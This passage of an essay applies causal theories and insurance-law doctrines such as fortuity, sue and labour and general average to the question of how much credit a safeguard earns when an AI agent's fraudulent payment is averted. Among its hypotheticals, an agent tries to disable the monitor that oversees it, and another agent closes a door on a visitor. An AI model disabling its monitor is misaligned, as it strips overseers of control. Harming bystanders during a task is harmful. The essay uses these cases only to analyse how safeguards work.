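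| Expired credential alone | A cause | A cause |

Better variables do not help when a safeguard leads to the danger it then stops. In a variant Hitchcock describes, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Similarly, suppose a company lets its agent make payments only because it has bought a filter, and would otherwise have kept a careful employee on the job. If the agent made the same attempt with no filter in place, the money would be lost, so the filter is a cause of the company's keeping it. But without the filter, the agent would not have made the attempt. Halpern concedes that every version of the definition credits the antidote in Hitchcock's case, and relies on normality to withdraw that credit, since the imagined state, in which the coffee is poisoned without the antidote, contradicts the story. An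 operator who adds up blocked payments to work out what a filter has saved would make the same mistake of assuming that the attempts would have happened without it.

### Disabling what would have stopped something

If an expired credential is the only obstacle to a fraudulent transfer and someone in IT renews it, the renewal doesn't transfer any money, but it removes the obstacle. This is double prevention, in which one event prevents a second from preventing a third. In Hall's best-known example, an enemy fighter would have shot down a bomber, but a malfunction destroys the fighter first, and the bomber reaches its target.

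The target would have survived without the malfunction, so the malfunction is a cause of its destruction under both the but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definition. *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow, 2023) sets out two arguments Hall makes against this conclusion. The first is that causes should connect to their effects through a chain of neighbouring events, but the malfunction happens far from anything the bomber does. The second is that causation should be transitive, meaning that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third, but double prevention produces counterexamples. For example, Billy runs to save a bottle from a falling branch, trips on the way, and the bottle breaks. His running caused the trip, and the trip stopped him from protecting the bottle, but nobody would say that his running broke it.

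Skow replies that these arguments hold for only some double preventions. On Skow's view, interrupting something that is already preventing an effect counts as causing the effect, but stopping it before it starts does not. Pulling a gun's trigger plainly causes the shot, and it does so by removing a catch that has been holding back a spring. The malfunction is a case of the second kind, because it takes out a fighter that had not yet begun to interfere.

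Renewing the credential could count as either interrupting or blocking. If the payment system had been refusing the agent's requests all night, the renewal interrupted a safeguard, or a piece of luck, that was already at work. If the renewal came before the agent tried anything, it only removed an obstacle in advance. In both cases the company loses $20,000 that it would have kept if nobody had renewed the credential, so the distinction adds little to preventing the next loss. It may matter more for blame, since Skow suggests, without relying on it heavily, that interrupting is morally closer to doing harm and blocking is closer to allowing it.

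Skow's view gives an unhelpful answer when one safeguard protects another. Suppose an agent tries to switch off the monitor that watches it, a permission check blocks the attempt, and the monitor later stops a fraudulent payment. The check acted before anything had begun to disable the monitor, so on Skow's view it did not cause the monitor to stop the payment. But the check is worth keeping, because without it the company would have lost the money.

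### A safeguard that was both unused and broken

In 1928 an Alabama court decided *Saunders System Birmingham Co v Adams*, which inspired a much-discussed puzzle. In the puzzle, a rental company fails to find and repair a car's defective brakes. The driver, unaware of the defect, fails to brake and hits a pedestrian. Repairing the brakes alone would not have helped, because the driver never used them, and neither would braking alone, because the brakes did not work.

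An agent's operator can face the same puzzle. Suppose the company has an emergency stop button for its agent, but a technician has disconnected it, and the employee on duty never presses it. The money goes to the fraudster. The technician can truthfully say that a connected button would have changed nothing, since nobody pressed it, and the employee can say the same about pressing a disconnected one. If an expired credential had stopped the transfer, the company might never have looked at either fault.

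Fischer models the car with two equations. The brakes operate if the company repaired them and the driver applies them, and the car hits the pedestrian if the brakes do not operate. Swapping the company and the driver leaves the model unchanged, so any definition that depends only on the model's structure must treat them alike. Under the 2005 definition, the company's failure to repair the brakes and the driver's failure to apply them are both causes. Under the 2015 version, each is part of a joint cause.

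In 2011 the legal scholar Richard Wright held that only the driver caused the injury, because the sequence that should have stopped the car broke down first at the pedal. By 2022 he had switched to the company, whose failure came earlier in time. Fischer also tests a model that would favour the driver as the cause. It adds a variable for "the brakes fail when someone applies them", which gives it the same structure as the refusal model. Fischer rejects it because it is odd to describe defective brakes as failing only when someone presses the pedal, and because no process leads from not braking to the collision except through whether the brakes work.

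These objections are weaker against the refusal model. A refusal is an event, unlike a brake defect, because a payment system can refuse only a request that reaches it. The filter also ends the request on its own, before the credential can affect it.

Further facts could break the tie between the driver and the company. If the driver could have swerved, the driver's inaction would be the only cause, because swerving would have saved the pedestrian even with bad brakes. The employee might likewise have been able to phone the bank. One failure may also have led to the other. Fischer discusses a hypothetical painter who throws a spray can into the trash without reading its label, which warns about fumes but not about explosions. The can explodes when the trash burns. Most test subjects gave priority to the missing warning, and Fischer's explanation is that a conspicuous warning about explosions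 might have caught the painter's eye. Similarly, an emergency stop may have an alarm that signals when to press it. If the fault that disconnected the button also silenced the alarm, nobody pressed the button because the equipment was broken, and retraining the employee would not fix the problem.

### How much credit

Calling a filter "part of a cause" does not show whether it had one backup or ten. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of responsibility. In their example, each person who votes for the winner of an election is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents among AI agents, gives the formula as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the one in question. At 6–5, every winning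 vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

The filter alone has a degree of 1. In the plain model of the filter with a backup, the investigator must first make the credential valid, so the filter and the credential each have a degree of 1/2. With three separate backups, the filter's degree would be 1/4. In the refusal model it is 1 again, because holding the refusal at its actual value changes nothing. The degree, like the verdict, therefore depends on the choice of variables. The formula needs adjusting for definitions that never change other variables. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) uses one divided by the size of the minimal set, which also gives 1/2 for the filter and the credential together.

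*AUDITA* stresses that these degrees are not shares and need not add up to one, so it would be a mistake to multiply $20,000 by 1/2 and report that the filter saved $10,000. The degrees also do not reflect how reliable the backup is. A filter gets 1/2 whether the backup is a reviewer who often misses forged invoices or a barrier that never fails.

Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty with a "degree of blame", the average degree of responsibility over the situations a person considers possible. The same averaging works for credit. Suppose an investigator cannot recover the credential's expiry time but thinks there is a 70% chance that the credential had expired before the attempt. In the plain model, the filter's expected degree of responsibility is 0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65.

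### A rival theory

Andreas and Günther turn the test around. Rather than remove the candidate cause and see whether the outcome disappears, they erase enough information about what happened to leave the outcome open, then put the candidate in and see whether the outcome follows. It must still follow when any of the actual events are put back. They add that the candidate's absence must not be able to produce the outcome in the same way. Their theory agrees with Halpern's on early and late preemption, on ordinary prevention and on double prevention. It differs on these cases:

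| Case | Halpern's 2015 definition | Andreas and Günther |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two soldiers' bullets each suffice to kill a prisoner | The two shots together are the cause | Each shot is a cause, and so are both together |
| Someone flips a railway switch, and the train arrives by the right track instead of the left | The flip is a cause of the arrival | The flip is not a cause |
| A boulder falls, a hiker sees it and ducks, and the hike continues | The boulder's fall is a cause of the hike continuing | The fall is not a cause |

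Andreas and Günther's theory gives each of the two reviewers full credit for stopping the payment, which is how many people talk about reviewers. The switch corresponds to software that sends a payment to one of two reviewers, both of whom would reject it, and it seems right that the routing did not save the money. The boulder resembles the filter that the company bought before it let the agent make payments, since each brings both a danger and its remedy. The theory gives that filter no credit, without appealing to normality, because the equations rule out a loss whether or not the company buys it.

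Halpern partly resolves the switch case. The flip counts as a cause only in a model with separate variables for the train taking each track, and taking normality into account rules it out there. Andreas and Günther admit that they have no solution to bogus prevention. Their theory gives full credit to each of two sufficient causes. The harmless payment has the same structure in the plain model, so the filter gets full credit for holding up a supplier's money, which is worse than the partial credit it gets under Halpern's theory.

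Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, also points out that Andreas and Günther have published seven definitions of causation and changed their minds about why a switch differs from early preemption. In 2022 they attributed the difference to the structure of the case, but in later work they attribute it to which events depart from a default. This change weakens their appeals to intuition about these cases. Beckers also proves that their 2025 definition, which they present as an alternative to counterfactual theories, is equivalent to a counterfactual one.

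*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a universal definition of actual cause as elusive and notes that some authors now prefer several concepts to one. But for the filter with a backup, the choice of theory matters less than the choice of variables. Under both Halpern's definition and Andreas and Günther's, the filter is a cause in the refusal model and the expired credential is not.

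## Insurance law's test of chance: what the parties knew and controlled

An investigator uses the causal theories after the event, when every fact can be gathered, to work out what stopped the payment. Insurance law defines chance from an earlier point, before anyone knows the outcome. Insurers pay only for losses that depend on chance, as far as the two parties to the policy know and can control. Lawyers call this requirement fortuity, and they call a loss that meets it fortuitous. Applying the same idea to an averted failure would mean asking whether the company had left its $20,000 to chance before its purchasing agent read the forged invoice.

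Scheuermann (2017) explains in *Fortuity, Intent, and Causation in Liability Insurance Law* that a policyholder transfers the risk of a loss, not a certain loss. Insurers set their prices by pooling many such risks, and those prices will be wrong if a policyholder can decide that the loss will happen. In *Chase Manhattan Bank v. New Hampshire Insurance Company* (New York, 2002, published by FindLaw), the judge quoted an earlier court's comparison of a policy to a wager. The contract "is not a fair bet" if the loss has already occurred or the buyer secretly knows that it will.

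### How the law defines chance

The *Restatement of Contracts*, a 1932 summary of American contract law, defines a fortuitous event as one that depends on chance "so far as the parties to the contract are aware" (quoted in *Chapter 8 Fortuity*). According to Property Insurance Coverage Law's *All Risk Fortuity Basics*, such an event may be beyond anyone's power to bring about, may be under the control of third persons, or may already have happened without the parties knowing. An owner can therefore insure a ship that has already sunk, provided that neither the owner nor the insurer knows it has.

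Section 1101 of New York's Insurance Law, *Definitions; doing an insurance business*, defines a fortuitous event as "any occurrence or failure to occur" that is "to a substantial extent beyond the control of either party", or that the parties assume to be so. Something that fails to happen can therefore be fortuitous. In the Chase Manhattan case, a bank had insured loans to a film producer against the risk that money would not arrive.

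The insurers in that case argued that the structure of the deal made one of the losses inevitable and that the bank could have prevented it. The judge held that neither point would matter even if true. The parties had treated the loss as beyond their control when they signed, which satisfied the New York definition. The policy also covered only this one possible loss, so the insurers' reading would have left the bank with no coverage.

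### What defeats fortuity and what does not

Almost every injury looks like chance to the injured person. Scheuermann notes that courts usually judge from the policyholder's point of view instead, and the judge in the Chase Manhattan case added that they assess fortuity as of the start of the policy. A loss that becomes inevitable halfway through the policy year can therefore still be fortuitous.

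A loss can be fortuitous even if the insured's negligence caused it. *Insuring Fortuity—and Intent* (Knutsen and Stempel, 2022) gives the example of a trucking company that knows its trucks will have some collisions however careful it is, but doesn't know which trucks or when. If insurers could refuse to cover any loss the company should have foreseen, they would never pay for negligence, which is most of what liability insurance is for.

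A known loss defeats coverage, as does a loss in progress, such as a wall that the owner can already see cracking. Standard liability policies also exclude harm "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". Knutsen and Stempel read this exclusion narrowly, so that it applies only if the policyholder meant to do the act and either meant to cause the harm or was sure it would happen.

Parties who both know about a loss can still agree to insure it if something about it remains uncertain. Scheuermann's example is the MGM Grand hotel fire. The hotel's owners bought liability cover after people had been hurt but before anyone knew how much the courts would make them pay.

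### Knowledge or certainty

Courts disagree about whether chance depends on the policyholder's state of mind. Cozen and Bennett (1985), in *Fortuity*, describe a shift in property insurance from an objective test, whether the loss was certain to occur, to a subjective one, whether the policyholder knew it was certain. In one of their examples, design errors made an ore-processing plant certain to collapse. Under the subjective test, the collapse is fortuitous if the owner did not know about the errors, even if any competent engineer would have spotted them. Cozen and Bennett dislike this result because insurers never meant to cover losses that were certain.

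The Chase Manhattan decision is on the subjective side, because what the parties assumed outweighed what was true. A 2022 California case, *Ghukasian v. Aegis Security Insurance*, is on the objective side. A landowner hired contractors to cut down trees and level ground that she wrongly believed was hers. As the Delaware Superior Court recounts in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), the California court found no accident because she had meant the contractors to do what they did, and her mistake about the boundary was irrelevant.

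Scheuermann, a lawyer who represents policyholders, thinks such rulings misunderstand control. He says a person fully controls an act only if they control their own movements, act for a purpose they freely chose, are right about most of the circumstances that matter, and act because of those beliefs and desires. The landowner was wrong about a circumstance that mattered, so the damage was partly an accident for her even though she ordered the work.

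### Who has to prove it

The policyholder has to prove that a loss was fortuitous. New York's highest court confirmed this in 2002, in *Consolidated Edison v. Allstate*, for policies that cover an "accident" or "occurrence". The insurer then has to prove any exclusion it relies on.

Cozen and Bennett say that policyholders usually meet this burden easily, but it matters when nobody can tell what happened. In *Mellon v. Federal Insurance*, a case from the 1920s, a steamship had two damaged boilers. One burst during a pressure test, and the owner recovered the cost. The other developed cracks, and the owner recovered nothing for it because the judge could not determine whether the cracks came from a hidden defect, wear or gradual decay.

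An operator who claims that a safeguard averted a failure is in a similar position. If the records cannot show whether the safeguard was working, a rule modelled on *Mellon* would deny the operator credit. That would not prove that luck prevented the harm, because the safeguard may still have worked.

### Outside accidents and inherent vice

Some losses come from the insured thing itself, as when fruit rots or wine turns sour. Insurers call this inherent vice and don't cover it, because such goods do this if nothing interferes. The leading case is *British & Foreign Marine Insurance v. Gaunt*, which the House of Lords decided in 1921. Bales of Patagonian wool had reached England badly damaged by fresh water. The buyer won because the evidence pointed to an accident on the way. But Lord Sumner explained that even an "all risks" policy covers "a risk, not a certainty", meaning something that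 happens to the goods from outside rather than their natural behaviour.

Many losses are hard to classify because they need both a weak object and an outside push. In an early American case that Cozen and Bennett describe, a barge full of oil began to sink in smooth water half an hour after leaving port, because its seams had opened under the weight of its cargo. The owner lost the case. The UK Supreme Court reached the opposite result in 2011 for an oil rig, the Cendor MOPU, which was travelling by barge from Texas to Malaysia. Its three legs broke off near South Africa after the motion of the sea had fatigued the steel. The weather was no worse than people expect on that route, and the insurers blamed the legs. The court held that this was not inherent vice, because the legs broke under the action of the waves and not through their own nature alone.

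### From losses to averted failures

Applying the fortuity test to an averted failure means asking whether the operator, given what it knew and controlled before the run, left the absence of harm to chance. Neither the judges in these cases nor Scheuermann, Knutsen and Stempel apply it this way. They consider fortuity because somebody has claimed for a loss, so applying their rules to a harm that never happened extends the law and does not have their authority.

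Here is how the test applies to the five payments, assuming that the filter reliably blocks payees not on the approved list and that nobody at the company knew the credential had expired.

| Version | What the company knew and controlled before the run | Did it leave the outcome to chance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter alone | A reliable filter | No |
| Filter with a backup | A reliable filter | No |
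| Two reviewers | A rule that both must approve | No, if reviewers rarely miss forgeries |
| Harmless payment | A reliable filter | No |
| Expired credential alone | Nothing that would catch a forged invoice | Yes |

Fortuity differs most clearly from the causal theories in the last row, where the but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definition both give the expired credential full credit but fortuity counts the stop as chance. Suppose the company had instead noticed the expiry and deliberately left the credential unrenewed until it could install a filter. The payment would fail in the same way at the same step, but the company would no longer be depending on chance. A causal model of the payment would not show this difference, because nothing on the payment's path would have changed.

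An investigator who applies the fortuity test to the filter and its backup can skip the argument over variables, including whether to model the refusal that never happened, because the company had a reliable filter before the run and did not know about the credential. Under the but-for test, the filter gets no credit in this case.

Suppose the filter catches only one forged invoice in ten, the company knows this, and the filter happens to catch today's. If nothing else would have stopped the payment, the filter was the cause under any of the causal theories, but the company still left its money to chance.

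The fortuity test works less well for the harmless payment. The company could not tell in advance whether the payee was genuine, so the test gives the same result as for a real fraud. It measures how well the company had protected itself but cannot show whether there was anything to prevent.

The question of inherent vice applies in reverse when an agent stops itself, because the agent's own nature may have prevented the loss. If the operator has tested the agent and knows that it always queries changed bank details, the stop comes from the agent's ordinary behaviour, as sourness comes from wine, and the operator did not leave it to chance. If the agent happened to run out of steps just before the payment page, the operator did leave the stop to chance. If the operator's bank holds the transfer, a third person controls the stop, and both the *Restatement* and the New York definition allow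 such an event to be fortuitous.

### Which standard to carry over

The difference between objective and subjective standards matters more for averted failures than for losses. Under the old objective standard, the company's narrowest escape would not count as luck, because the expired credential made the payment certain to fail. The same would be true of any obstacle that was bound to work, whether or not anyone knew it was there.

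The subjective standard has the opposite fault. Suppose a software update has switched off the filter, but the company believes it is still running, and the expired credential stops the payment. The New York wording suggests that it is enough for the company to have assumed it was in control, in which case the absence of harm was not fortuitous. In ordinary insurance, a rule based on belief protects an honestly mistaken buyer, but here it would reward a company for never checking its filter.

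Scheuermann's account of control gives a better answer, although he developed it for liability claims. Control requires correct beliefs about the circumstances that matter. A company that is wrong about whether its filter is on, or doesn't know that its credential has expired, does not control the outcome, so its escape is luck. When a failure is averted, then, the operator should get credit only for protection that was in place and that it knew about.

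### Can the absence of a loss be fortuitous?

Someone could object that fortuity only makes sense as a test for losses. Courts use it to decide whether an insurer must pay, and when nothing has gone wrong there is usually nothing to pay, though insurers sometimes reimburse the cost of averting a loss, under separate rules. They could also argue that if a fire in a building with sprinklers would be a matter of chance, then so is the absence of a fire. No filter is perfect, so a fraud that got past one would normally be a fortuitous loss. By the same reasoning, every payment that the filter stopped would be a fortuitous escape, and the test would put good safeguards and expired credentials in the same category.

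One reply to the first part comes from New York's statute, which defines a fortuitous event to include failures to occur and doesn't require the event to be harmful. The harm requirement is in the separate definition of an insurance contract, under which the event must damage an interest of the policyholder. The statute's idea of chance therefore applies equally well to a welcome non-event.

The reply to the second part is that control comes in degrees, which the words "to a substantial extent" allow for. At one end of the scale are policyholders who make a loss certain, and insurance law is mostly concerned with identifying them. At the other end are operators who make it nearly certain that no loss will occur. An insurer can treat everyone in between alike because it only has to decide whether to pay, but an operator judging its own protection has to consider where on the scale it was.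 A filter that misses one forgery in a thousand leaves much less to chance than one that misses nine in ten, even though either could let a fraud through.

With this reply, the insurance test can be applied consistently to AI agents, but insurance law sets no threshold for how reliable a safeguard must be before the outcome stops counting as chance. The operator or a regulator must decide whether a filter that misses one forgery in twenty leaves the money to chance.

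### Arguments over fortuity for AI products

Thousands of lawsuits allege that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, designed its platforms to addict children. Meta asked its insurers to pay for its defence. In February 2026 the Delaware Superior Court, applying California law, ruled that the insurers did not have to pay because the lawsuits did not describe an accident.

The court asked whether the lawsuits alleged anything other than deliberate conduct, and if not, whether they alleged some additional, unexpected and independent event that caused the harm. Meta replied that it never meant to hurt anyone and that every group of plaintiffs had accused it of negligence, along with more deliberate wrongs. The judge held that neither point helped Meta, because the lawsuits alleged that it had deliberately built features to keep people on its platforms. The judge considered that alleged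 conduct rather than the plaintiffs' legal label for it. Whether Meta had really done so was for the courts hearing those lawsuits to decide. An accident would have required something truly inadvertent, such as a misprint in an advertisement or a slip of a chainsaw. Harmful content from users was not an independent event either, because the lawsuits alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to deliver users' content.

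In March 2026 a jury found Meta negligent in one of the underlying cases, and Meta asked the judge to reconsider the insurance ruling. The Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026) rejected the request because, under California law, a company can be negligent without there having been an accident within the meaning of its policy. The order also cleared the way for an appeal. The insurance ruling covers only the duty to pay for a defence, which depends on what the lawsuits allege. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) quotes Tae Andrews, a lawyer for policyholders, who said the ruling continued a trend in Delaware of "hollowing out" that duty.

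The ruling is hard to reconcile with Knutsen and Stempel's view that the policyholder must intend the harm as well as the act. Almost every feature of a software product is a deliberate choice. Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, reports that insurers are now asking whether harm from addictive design can ever be an insurable accident. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities*, advises companies that deploy AI agents to review their cover.

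A company may still have a stronger case for coverage of an agent's actions than Meta had for its platforms. Suppose a company uses an agent to run a factory's automatic doors, and the agent closes one on a visitor. The company chose to deploy the agent but did not choose that action. Its lawyers could cite a 2018 California case, *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer*, in which a construction firm had negligently hired an employee who sexually assaulted a child. The court treated the assault as unforeseen from the employer's point of view, so the hiring could lead to a covered loss. The insurer could respond with an opioid case in which a federal court found that addiction was a practically inevitable result of how a distributor sold its drugs.

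A record of averted failures could determine which of these arguments succeeds. In *Navigators v. Moorefield*, another California case, a contractor laid carpet tiles knowing that vapour might damage the floor, but underestimated the risk. The court held that the moisture damage was not an accident. If the factory's logs showed ten occasions when the agent nearly closed the door on people who happened to step back, the insurer could argue that the company, like the contractor, knew the risk. Operators who record near misses honestly could therefore weaken their own insurance claims unless they also fix the cause.

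Many insurers are avoiding the argument by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) for products liability removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. The definition in these forms covers machine-learning systems that can create content or responses, including text and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Most agents that run on language models seem to fit this definition. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a lawyer told Insurance Journal that by July 2026 more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms.

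Such an exclusion applies whether or not the harm was an accident, and however good the operator's safeguards were. If the door injures the visitor because of the agent, the insurer does not pay. Before insurers introduced these forms, according to the law firm Fenwick, AI losses often fell under policies written for other purposes, such as cyber insurance or cover for software errors, even though those policies did not say they covered AI. Barnes & Thornburg reports that specialist AI policies are beginning to fill the gap.

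## How courts treat averted losses and losses with two sufficient causes

Fortuity concerns what a company knew and controlled before the run. Courts sometimes also have to consider a harm that someone says would have happened but did not, as when a person spends money to prevent a loss and wants someone else to pay part of the cost. Shipping law has handled such claims in two ways for centuries. Under "sue and labour", an insurer repays what an owner spent to avert an insured loss. Under "general average", everyone with property on a voyage shares the cost of a sacrifice that saved it. Insurance courts have also had to rule on losses that did happen and had two causes, each sufficient by itself.

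### Sue and labour

The oldest known Anglo-American marine insurance policy, written in 1613 for a ship called the *Tiger*, had a sue and labour clause, according to *Allocation of the Costs of Preventing an Insured Loss* (1971), a note in the Columbia Law Review. "Sue" here means "pursue". At first the clause only let owners rescue damaged property without losing the right to claim for a total loss. Some time before 1783, insurers added a promise to contribute to the cost of the rescue. They wanted captains to act at once, and they tolerated padded and even invented claims to achieve this.

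Under section 78 of Britain's *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, an owner whose policy has a suing and labouring clause can recover expenses "properly incurred" under it, even when the insurer has already paid for a total loss. The owner cannot recover the cost of averting a loss that the policy would not have covered. The section also requires owners to take reasonable measures to avert or minimise a loss.

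Repaying someone for averting a loss seems to require an answer to the but-for question. The Columbia note lists three things a liability insurer would have to determine: whether the loss would have occurred without the spending, whether the policyholder would have been liable for it, and how large the damages would have been. (The size matters because policies have deductibles and upper limits.)

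In *Integrated Container Service v British Traders Insurance* (November 1983), the English Court of Appeal considered how certain an averted loss must have been. An American company had leased 1,016 containers to a Japanese shipping line that went bankrupt in 1975, leaving them "scattered over the Far East" (Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, *Integrated Container Service v. British Trader Insurance Co*). The company recovered all but two, at a cost of $133,943, and claimed $53,777 from insurers who had taken about 40% of the risk. Ōtani (大谷, 1992), a Japanese commentary that translates the judgments in full, reports that ports and warehouses were holding containers against unpaid charges and could eventually have sold them, and that the port in Manila wanted three times what the containers were worth.

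The insurers argued that the company had to show a loss would "very probably" have occurred, a phrase from an 1878 judgment by Lord Justice Brett. Lord Justice Eveleigh replied that neither the clause nor the Act contained this requirement, and that Brett had been describing the case in front of him, not setting a threshold. The company only had to show that there was a risk of a loss the insurers would have to bear, and that it had acted reasonably to avert the loss.

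Eveleigh's main reason was that an owner with a duty to act also has a right to repayment. *Saving Acts in the Law of Marine Insurance* (Khurram, 2005) quotes his standard for that duty, the conduct of "a reasonable man intent upon preserving his property". If repayment required more proof than the duty did, an owner facing a moderate risk might have to either bear the whole cost of acting or lose the claim for having done nothing. Eveleigh also refused to let insurers avoid repayment by showing, after an exhaustive investigation, that they would never have had to pay for a loss.

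Suppose this rule applied to the version of the payment where the expired credential is the only obstacle. An employee who knows nothing about the credential sees the agent preparing to pay the fraudster and hires a contractor for $2,000 to shut it down that evening. By the but-for test, the shutdown prevented nothing. But if the company's policy covered the fraud and had a sue and labour clause, the company would have a good claim for the $2,000, because a reasonable person with the employee's information would have acted. The insurer's best reply would be that there was never any risk, since the payment was certain to fail. Eveleigh's refusal to judge with hindsight counts against that reply. However, the containers in his case really were in danger, so he didn't have to decide a case where there was no danger.

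An insurer can owe the cost of a rescue attempt even if the attempt fails. In *Home Insurance v Ciconett*, a 1950 American case, the insurer of a sunken vessel had to pay for a failed attempt to raise it, on top of the full value of the policy.

A policy's wording can require more. In *Clothing Management Technology Ltd v Beazley Solutions Ltd* (2012), decided by the High Court of Justice, garments were stuck in a Moroccan factory that unpaid workers had occupied. The policy required the owner to act "as if uninsured", and the insurers promised to pay for protective measures that were "both reasonable and necessary". The employee's shutdown was reasonable, but the company would find it harder to argue that it was necessary once somebody discovered the expired credential. Insurance Law Monthly's *Suing and labouring* reports that nearly all modern marine policies have a sue and labour clause,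 but that parts of the law remain uncertain.

The sue and labour cases don't cover the filter, because they concern people who respond to a threat they have noticed. The Columbia note separates emergency spending from standing precautions, such as a shopkeeper's night watchman, and leaves the parties to negotiate the cost of precautions. *Aversion and Minimisation of Loss*, in Marine Insurance: Law and Practice, likewise makes the owner responsible for ordinary precautions, such as sending insured cattle to sea with enough fodder. A safeguard designed in advance may stop hundreds of payments without anyone noticing a threat, and no court has to put a value on what it averted.

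### When the policy does not mention prevention

Most American courts have refused to make insurers pay for prevention unless the policy provides for it. In one Tennessee case, a homeowner with fire insurance called a private fire department, which put out the fire with little damage. The court held that the policy covered loss by fire but not the firefighters' bill.

The best-known exception is *Leebov v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty Company*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 1960. Mike Leebov, a builder, was digging into a hillside in Pittsburgh in November 1950 when the land began to slide and the porch of a house above collapsed. He stopped work, drove his trucks against the bank, staked them in place and hired an expert to shore up the slope. The work cost $13,047.57. The court made his liability insurer pay, although the policy did not mention prevention.

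Justice Musmanno reasoned that if Leebov had done nothing, the insurer would have owed far more, perhaps $100,000, and that it would be "an equivocal type of justice" to cover builders who let a disaster happen but charge those who prevent one. This argument depends on a counterfactual, for which the court had evidence. The city had ordered people living nearby out of their homes for two months, which suggested that the danger was serious. Leebov would also have been liable, because Pennsylvania law makes anyone who removes the support from neighbouring land liable for damage to it, even without negligence. The court did not calculate the likely damages, since they only had to exceed what Leebov had spent.

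The Columbia note suggests quasi-contract as a better legal basis than the one Musmanno gave. Under quasi-contract, someone who benefits another person can sometimes claim the value of the benefit when it would be unjust for the recipient to keep it for free. But the shoring also benefited the homeowners on the hill and their insurers, and it is not obvious why Leebov's insurer should pay the whole bill. A safeguard on an AI agent raises the same difficulty, because a filter that catches a forged invoice may protect the company, its bank and the supplier whose name the fraudster used.

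The English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in 1996, in *Yorkshire Water v Sun Alliance*. The embankment of a waste tip had failed and sent a vast quantity of sewage sludge into a river, according to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Yorkshire Water Services Ltd. v. Sun Alliance & London Insurance Plc* (1997). The water company carried out works to reduce flooding and claimed the cost under its public liability policies. Its claim depended on an unwritten term that the policyholder would make reasonable efforts to prevent losses and the insurer would repay the cost. The court held that the policies did not cover the works. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith described American courts as having "a much more benign attitude towards the insured" and attributed this partly to the "folly" argument in *Leebov*, in a passage quoted in the case summary *Yorkshire Water Services Ltd v Sun Alliance and London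 Insurance Plc*.

A later English judge followed this decision, as the law firm Pinsent Masons describes in *Bartoline Limited v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance PLC and another*. The judge reasoned that a liability policy pays "damages", and that without an express term, a company has no general duty to its insurer to prevent losses, so it cannot pass on the cost of preventing them. The two countries' rulings differ partly because the policies were worded differently. The Pennsylvania court distinguished an earlier New Hampshire case because that policy covered only sums payable "as damages", while Leebov's covered sums he had to pay "by reason of" his liability. MacDonald Eggers disagrees with the English position in *Sue and Labour and Beyond*, arguing that because a policyholder who fails to limit a loss cannot recover the avoidable part of it, one who does limit it should get the cost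 back.

To apply these cases to the filter alone, suppose the $20,000 belongs to a client, so the company would be liable for losing it. The filter blocks the payment, and the company then spends $5,000 urgently checking whether the agent has accepted other forged invoices from the fraudster. It finds two and cancels the payments. Under *Leebov*, the company could claim the $5,000 if it showed that the two payments would have gone through and that it would have had to repay the client. Under *Yorkshire Water*, it could not claim the money unless its policy had a clause on prevention. The check was equally useful in both countries. The English result depends on what the insurer agreed to cover, so a refusal to pay would not mean that the check prevented nothing.

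### General average and the fire that did not exist

If a captain throws one merchant's cargo overboard to save the ship in a storm, the owners of the ship and the other cargo owe that merchant a contribution in proportion to the value of what each had at stake. Suppose the ship is worth $6 million and carries two cargoes worth $3 million and $1 million, and the captain throws the $1 million cargo overboard. The shipowner pays $600,000, the owner of the larger cargo pays $300,000, and the merchant whose cargo was lost bears the remaining $100,000.

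Under the 1906 Act, a sacrifice must be voluntary and reasonable, and made in time of peril to preserve the property. Khurram explains that in English law the peril must be real, though the ship need not be caught in it yet. In *Watson v Firemen's Fund* (1922), a captain reasonably believed that there was a fire in the hold and turned steam onto the cargo to put it out. There was no fire, and the court held that the steam damage was not a general average loss. An American court had taken a different view in *The Wordsworth* (1898), allowing a claim for a sacrifice that a captain had made in the reasonable but mistaken belief that the ship was in imminent danger.

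English judges are more forgiving about how a captain responds once a danger exists. In *Corry v Coulthard* (1877), a loose mainmast was rolling about in a gale and the crew feared it would pierce the ship's bottom, so the captain had it cut away. Chief Justice Cockburn held that the captain's judgment did not have to prove correct, provided it was reasonable and prudent at the time. Together with *Watson*, this gives a two-part test in which the court uses hindsight to decide whether the danger existed, but not to judge the captain's decision.

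Courts may also have to ask what the sacrificed property was worth when it was given up. In *Shepherd v Kottgen*, also from 1877, the jury found that the mast was already hopelessly lost when the captain cut it away, so its owner had sacrificed nothing and could not claim a contribution. In *Johnson v Chapman* (1865), the owner of deck cargo did recover a contribution after the crew threw it overboard. The cargo had broken loose in a storm and was blocking the pumps, but it was only a little wet and the crew could have stowed it again in fine weather.

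Finally, some of the property has to survive. The *Penlee*, carrying sugar from Cuba, put into the Azores for repairs after a hurricane, then caught fire at sea and was lost with all its cargo. The shipowner got no contribution to the cost of the stop in port, because the cargo owners had nothing left at the end of the voyage. Sue and labour has no such requirement, as *Ciconett* illustrates.

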